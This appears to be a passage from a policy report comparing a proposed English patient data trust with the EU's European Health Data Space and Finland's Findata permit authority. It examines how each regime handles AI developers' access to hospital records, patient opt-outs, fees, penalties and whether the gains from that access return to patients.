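A trust can refuse access only to the data it controls. In January 2026 the Swiss Personalized Health Network published a catalogue of hospital data on more than 800,000 patients (SPHN, *Clinical data from 800,000 patients unlocked*, 2026). The patients had agreed to the reuse of their data for research, according to BioAlps' *SPHN releases clinical data from 800,000 patients*. A developer looking for Swiss hospital records can apply through this network without dealing with MIDATA.

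An English trust would face the same difficulty. It would need thousands of GP practices to cooperate, and they might disagree about whether to work with it. Ministers could also require practices to send data elsewhere, and the Health Bill would strengthen that power.

Patients in England can already use a type 1 opt-out to keep their GP records out of research, which gives them one way to put pressure on the NHS without new data rights. A trust could ask its members to opt out together and return once the NHS had accepted certain conditions. This would let them negotiate as a group, unlike the patients who opted out separately in 2021. The tactic would be blunt, because a long dispute would deprive useful studies of data, and it would fail if ministers changed the opt-out.

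### Who would join, and who would be in charge?

Most people will not join a data trust on their own initiative. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that trusts could strengthen only those who already understand data, and suggest enrolling everyone else in a publicly funded default trust that they could leave. They compare this to automatic enrolment in a pension. Default enrolment would give the trust enough members, but patients who had never heard of it would not really have chosen their representatives, so it would have much the same weakness as an opt-out.

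People who join a data trust voluntarily are likely to differ from those who do not, which could bias research. This is less of a concern for the Manchester plan, because the team wanted to bring back people now missing from the data. Devaney (2023), who led the pilot, notes that opt-out rates were 7% in London and 4% in the North East and Yorkshire. If a trust persuaded some of the Londoners who had opted out to return, national data would become more representative, even if the trust's own members were unusual. If the trust became the only route to GP records, low membership would be a serious problem. Delacroix and Lawrence would accept a law requiring every trust to share certain health data. That would reduce the bias, but trustees could no longer bargain over that data.

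Low turnout would make the trust easier for an organised group to control. If 2,000 of the 20,000 members in the example voted on a proposal, 1,001 could decide what happened to the records of half a million people. A disease charity, a professional group or a company's supporters could assemble that many votes. Reserving board seats for patients, limiting board members' terms and publishing the reasons for each access decision would help. These measures would not make busy patients vote, but patients who lost confidence in the board could withdraw their data, which would give the trustees a reason to listen.

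Money is another source of influence. If the trust cost £1 a year per patient, or £500,000 in total, and charged OpenSAFELY's fee of £25,000 a year per project, it would need 20 projects at all times to cover its costs. Trustees who depended on that income might find it hard to turn away a company that offered more. Membership subscriptions would avoid this but could keep poorer patients from voting. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether trustees, like doctors, provide enough of a public service to justify public funding. Such funding would free them from commercial pressure but make them depend on the government, with which they might have to negotiate.

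Running costs would include insurance and enforcement as well as staff. PHG Foundation's *Data intermediaries for health* (2024) points out that it is unclear how trustees would insure themselves against the legal and reputational risks. Enforcement is also expensive. Powar and colleagues found that such organisations mostly rely on contracts and have few technical means of controlling what recipients do with data. A trust that sent out copies would therefore have the same problem as UK Biobank, however well its members had chosen the trustees. It could avoid this by giving access only in a secure data environment, which the NHS already has.

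Finally, someone has to supervise the trustees. Redhead and colleagues suggest exempting the trust from registration with the Charity Commission and putting it under another regulator, as the law does for most English universities. They mention NHS England as a possible regulator but acknowledge that many patients lost confidence in it in 2021. NHS England would also be supervising a body set up partly to bargain with it.

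### The five questions

| Question | What the trust would offer | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Can patients see the use? | A dashboard could show each project and its results | The team has built only a prototype |
| Can they refuse it with effect? | They could withdraw or, with the dashboard, refuse certain types of research | Developers might get the same records elsewhere, and trained models would remain |
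| Do they share in the decision? | They could elect trustees, become trustees and sit on the access committee | A small active minority could decide for everyone |
| Can an independent body stop it? | The trustees could refuse access, and a regulator would supervise them | No suitable regulator has the job |
| Do the gains return to them? | The trust could require fees, published results and NHS licences | Companies may reject the terms if they have other sources of data |

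The proposal's biggest improvement over the earlier cases is in how it handles what patients get in return for their data. NHS England could have asked GSK for a discount on its vaccine, and I-MED could have asked for cheaper software for public hospitals, but neither had to. Trustees with a legal duty to the public would at least have to consider whether a deal gave patients enough in return, and members could replace them if the deal did not.

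## The European Health Data Space: permits and public bodies in place of consent

The Manchester trust would need thousands of GP practices to choose to work with it, whereas the European Health Data Space (EHDS) requires hospitals and companies to supply health data for approved projects. A public body in each country decides which projects to approve. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the system, and most of its rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. Patients do not have to consent, but they can opt out.

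### An AI developer's application

The company in the earlier GDPR example wants to train a diagnostic model on a public hospital's records of about 300,000 patients. Today it needs the hospital's cooperation and, if the patients have not consented, a national law that covers the project. From 2029 it could apply to a health data access body, the public authority that decides on such requests.

The company would start with a public catalogue of data sets. Health data holders must describe the data they have and supply it when a project gets a permit. This duty covers 17 categories of data, including health records, reimbursement claims, disease registries, genetic data, clinical trials, biobanks and data from medical devices and wellness apps. It applies to private clinics and device makers as well as public hospitals. Individuals and businesses with fewer than ten staff are exempt unless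 a member state decides otherwise, so many small medical practices may not have to supply data.

Next, the company has to show that its project serves a permitted purpose. Some purposes, such as official statistics, are open only to public bodies. Companies can apply to use data for scientific research related to health, which expressly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The research must aim to benefit people such as patients or health professionals. Under Recital 61, "scientific research" should be read broadly to include privately funded work, so the company should qualify more easily than under the EDPB's six factors. The regulation also provides the safeguards that the GDPR requires for health data, so the company does not have to find a suitable national law. It still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, most likely its legitimate interest.

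The regulation prohibits using the data to raise a person's insurance premiums, turn down a job applicant, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco. These bans are much clearer than UK Biobank's public-interest test, but they apply to the data obtained under the permit. If the company trained a model to predict heart failure and later licensed it to an insurer, the insurer would be running the model on its own customers' data, and it is unclear whether the bans would cover this.

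In its application, the company names everyone who will work with the data, explains the expected benefit and describes its safeguards. It must also explain why anonymous data would not be enough, which should be easy if its model learns from individual scans and histories. The records it receives would then be pseudonymised, and only the access body or a trusted third party would hold the key to the codes. The access body has three months to decide and can take three more. If the application meets the legal criteria and the access body is satisfied about certain security risks, it must grant the permit.

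The hospital then has three months to hand over the records, and the access body normally has another two to make them available. The company could wait eight months for its data, or 14 if the access body and the hospital both use their extensions. It can submit a single application for records in several countries, but each country's access body makes its own decision.

#### Working in the secure environment

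The company trains its model in a secure data environment and never receives a copy of the records. Users of the environment may download only non-personal data, and the access body logs their activity and reviews whatever they want to take out. UK Biobank's platform lacked such a check when researchers exported participants' records.

This rule will be hard to apply to trained models. OpenSAFELY avoids the problem by banning them, but access bodies cannot do the same because the regulation makes training a permitted purpose. Article 73, which governs the secure environments, does not mention models. Presumably the company would have to convince the access body that nobody could extract patients' details from its model, and the access body would need staff who could test that claim.

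A permit lasts for up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. The records must be removed from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry. The company must publish the results within 18 months of finishing its work. The regulation does not specify whether the "results or output" include the model, so a company that plans to sell its model will probably publish only a description and some performance figures.

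#### Fees and penalties

Access bodies may charge for assessing applications and preparing data, and may pass on the hospital's costs. The fees must be proportionate to those costs. If the work cost €60,000, the company would pay up to about €60,000, whether its product later earned nothing or €100 million. Countries can set lower fees for university researchers, public bodies and very small firms.

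The heaviest fines are for using the data for a banned purpose, taking personal data out of the environment or trying to identify patients. They can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for working outside the permit can reach half that. The access body can also revoke the permit, stop the work and seek to exclude the company from the system for up to five years. A hospital that deliberately withholds data risks a fine for each day of delay.

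Neither list of fines covers failure to publish results. The access body could probably order the company to publish and then fine it for disobeying, and member states must set their own penalties for breaches not on the lists. Still, the duty to publish has weaker legal backing than the privacy rules, even though it does the most to give the public something back.

### What patients can refuse

Under Recital 52, member states can no longer require consent for secondary use through the EHDS. They may keep stricter safeguards for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps, but not for ordinary hospital records. A project that breaks a country's ethical rules remains illegal, unless the only rules it breaks are about consent. This is a loss for patients in countries where explicit consent is the default, as it is under the Dutch code of conduct, though the opt-out may be an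 improvement for patients whose hospitals already share records under a research law.

Article 71 lets patients opt out at any time without giving a reason, and change their minds later. Countries must make this easy. But an opt-out affects only permits granted after it. If an access body grants the company a ten-year permit on 1 June 2029 and a patient opts out the next day, the company can use her record until 2039, and perhaps until 2049 if it gets an extension.

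The opt-out also covers only the EHDS. Recital 52 leaves other arrangements in place, so a hospital could still share the record of a patient who had opted out with a company under a contract, if the GDPR allowed it. And Article 71 does not require countries to let patients refuse companies while still sharing their data with universities, which is the choice many people in the surveys wanted.

Member states may pass laws that override opt-outs for certain users and purposes. The applicant must be a public body or another organisation that has public health tasks or acts for a public authority, and must have no other timely and effective way to get the data. The purpose can be public health, policymaking, official statistics or "scientific research for important reasons of public interest", such as research on rare diseases. A company could not use this exception to develop its own product,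 but if a health ministry commissioned it to build a model for detecting a rare disease, it might be able to train the model on the records of people who had opted out.

### What patients can find out

Access bodies must publish each application soon after it arrives, and each permit or refusal, with reasons, within 30 working days of the decision. They must also list who has received which data and for what purpose, and later publish the results. This is in effect a data use register required by law. One advantage over most of the registers described earlier is that a patient who sees an application she dislikes can opt out before the decision.

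Few patients are likely to watch for applications, and nobody has to write to them about each one. The company may be able to rely on the GDPR's disproportionate-effort exemption, and Recital 66 treats the public information as a substitute for individual notice. The hospital's duty to inform patients should continue, but a general notice about the EHDS might satisfy it. A patient could therefore be unaware of a project until the company finds signs of a serious illness in her record. The company must then notify the access body, which alerts the hospital, and the hospital informs her or her doctor.

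Official publicity may add to the confusion. A leaflet by SPMS (2025), the Portuguese health ministry's digital services agency, describes patients as the owners of their data, with rights to "authorise or restrict its use" and to withdraw consent. It lists care and secondary use as separate aims, but does not make clear which of them these rights cover. A patient could easily conclude from it that researchers need her permission.

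### Findata, the Finnish precedent

Finland already has a permit authority for health data. Findata decides on applications that combine records from several public bodies or involve private providers. Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), by a company that carries out studies with such data, gives the authority's figures for that year:

| Findata in 2024 | Number |
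|---|---|
| Applications received | 316 |
| Decisions made | 340 |
| New permits granted | 114 |
| Amendments to permits | 183 |
| Decisions on data requests | 22 |
| Median time to a decision | 82 days |

Findata's median decision time is just under the three months the EHDS will allow, so nearly half of its decisions may have taken longer. Researchers also have to wait for the data after the decision. Other countries, with a larger workload, may often need the three-month extension.

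More than half of the decisions were amendments. When a project changes in Finland, the changes go back to the authority, whereas Foresight's developers worked under an agreement that outside advisers had last examined years earlier. All but 21 of the decisions were new permits, amendments or data requests, which suggests that Findata refused few applications outright. Applicants may have corrected weak proposals before the decision, or Findata may mainly check whether a project is lawful, a test most serious applicants can pass.

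Findata has less experience with AI product development. According to the government service site Suomi.fi, Findata grants access to pseudonymised records for scientific research, statistics, official planning and reporting, and teaching materials. Product development is not on that list, so an AI company would have to present its work as research to get these records.

Finnish researchers and companies have found the system hard to use. *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, by the Helsinki law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, reports that complaints about an unclear and cumbersome law led to a reform covering costs, permits and anonymisation, among other things. Since an amendment in 2026, clinical studies that use register data have not needed a permit under the Act, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*. People in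 clinical studies have often agreed to take part, so they may lose little protection. But the change shows how a slow permit system can end up covering less research, and the EHDS could face similar pressure.

### Preparations in late 2026

The main dates for secondary use run well into the next decade.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their access bodies and for the Commission to adopt the main technical rules |
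| 26 March 2029 | Most data become available, and the right to opt out applies |
| 26 March 2031 | The duty to supply data extends to genetic data, clinical trials, research cohorts and social or environmental data |
| 26 March 2032 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on enforcement |
| 26 March 2033 | Deadline for the Commission's first evaluation |

Access bodies may thus have to punish breaches for three years before they get common guidelines on how to do it.

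The Commission is filling in the details through implementing acts, which are binding rules adopted under the regulation. In April, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (European Commission, 2026) set out how the EHDS Board, which coordinates the member states, will work. In September the Commission settled what holders must state about their data sets, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law (*Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2098*, 2026). That month it also consulted on draft rules for the network linking national systems, which includes a tool for access bodies to share information about enforcement (Europalov, *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU*, 2026). By March 2027 it must also adopt standard application forms and requirements for secure environments. Those requirements may cover how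 developers get a trained model approved for release. TMF (2025), a German association for medical research, explains that a consultation on draft guidelines in autumn 2025 feeds into these acts.

Countries are at different stages. Finland can build on Findata, while Ireland has taken only a first legislative step, its Health Information Act, and plans further laws, according to Arthur Cox's *Data and Digital*. The Digital Omnibus could also affect the EHDS indirectly. The April 2026 version, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, would repeal the Data Governance Act, which the EHDS relies on for some procedures. The proposal's title does not list the EHDS regulation itself among the laws to be amended.

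### Democratic control or compulsory supply?

Supporters make an economic case and a democratic one. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market* presents the EHDS as the foundation for European leadership in health data, AI and the life sciences. The democratic case is that an elected parliament and national governments have decided what the data are for, who may use them and what happens to those who break the rules, whereas the Royal Free and DeepMind settled such questions between themselves.

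The rules also treat companies more equally. A start-up can apply for the same hospital records as a large competitor, and a hospital cannot refuse in order to favour a preferred partner. A company based outside the EU can apply only if its country qualifies, for instance by giving EU applicants comparable access, although an EU subsidiary could probably apply in its own right. The duty to supply data also covers device makers and sponsors of clinical trials.

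Critics reply that patients are forced to supply the data and have little say over its use, while companies keep the profits. The text of the regulation supports much of this criticism, but not all of it.

#### Patient seats

The regulation does not guarantee patients a seat on any decision-making body. Access bodies must "actively cooperate" with patients' representatives but need not give them a vote. The EHDS Board consists of two representatives from each member state. The steering group for the cross-border network may invite patients as observers. Patients are guaranteed a place in a stakeholder forum, along with industry, researchers and others, but the forum only exchanges information and views, and the Commission appoints its members and chairs its meetings. ICT&health's *Europese Commissie geeft zorgveld stem in uitvoering EHDS* reported in October 2026 that the Commission had announced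 the forum and a wider stakeholder community.

A country could still give patients voting seats on its access body, as Sagkriotis recommends for boards that grant access. Their power would be limited, because the body has to approve any application that meets the criteria. Patient members could question whether a project needed so many records or would benefit anyone, but they could not reject it because they thought the company would charge too much. The trustees in the Manchester proposal could reject a project for that reason.

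#### Appeals

Patients can complain to the access body, alone or as a group, if a breach of the rules on secondary use harms their rights or interests. A non-profit organisation can also complain for them. Complaints about ignored opt-outs go to the data protection regulator, which can impose fines. Patients can also claim compensation for non-financial damage, an important difference from Dinerstein's case in Chicago.

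The weakness is that a complaint about a permit goes first to the body that granted it. The regulation leaves other legal remedies open, so a patient could also go to court, but she would have to show that the permit affected her and broke a rule. She could not win by arguing that a lawful project gave patients a bad deal.

#### Sharing the gains

Under Recital 61, research with the data should lead to products "at affordable and fair prices" for people in the EU. A recital can guide a court's reading of the law but creates no duty by itself, and no article makes this one a condition of a permit. The fees cannot make up for the missing condition, because they only cover costs. Access bodies must report how many AI applications and other digital products result from the system, but not what they cost or which patients can get them.

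The public does get something in return. Companies must publish their results. Member states may make rules on sharing data sets that a user has corrected or annotated, and Recital 57 says the original holder should receive these free of charge. Governments can also bargain over prices when their health services buy the product, but by then the company already has its model, and if a government refuses to pay, its own patients go without it.

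Trade secrets receive closer attention than patients' objections. When a company's data contain trade secrets, the access body must consider how to protect them and must refuse access if a serious risk remains. A patient who objects to one project cannot ask the body to assess that objection and can only withdraw from all projects.

### The EHDS and the five questions

| Question | Answer under the regulation | Main weakness |
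|---|---|---|
| Can patients see the use? | Yes: access bodies publish applications, permits and results | Patients have to look for themselves |
| Can they refuse it with effect? | Yes, for later permits | Existing permits continue, and countries may make exceptions |
| Do they share in the decision? | Only through elected governments and consultation | No guaranteed vote on access bodies |
| Can an independent body stop it? | Yes: access bodies can refuse or revoke permits, and regulators can enforce opt-outs | They can stop unlawful projects, not unfair ones |
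| Do the gains return to them? | Partly, through published results and new products | Fair prices are an aim, not a condition |

The EHDS does better on the fourth question than any of the earlier cases. An access body decides whether to permit the work before it begins, controls the environment where it takes place, and can stop it without asking the hospital or the company. Much will depend on whether countries give access bodies enough money and technical staff.

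Before 2029, governments could improve some of the other answers by alerting patients to new applications and giving them seats on access bodies. It is less clear that a country could let patients refuse access only to companies, because Recital 52 limits the conditions that national law may add. The Commission must examine how people use the opt-out in its 2033 evaluation, and could recommend a companies-only option if many people leave the system altogether because they lack one.
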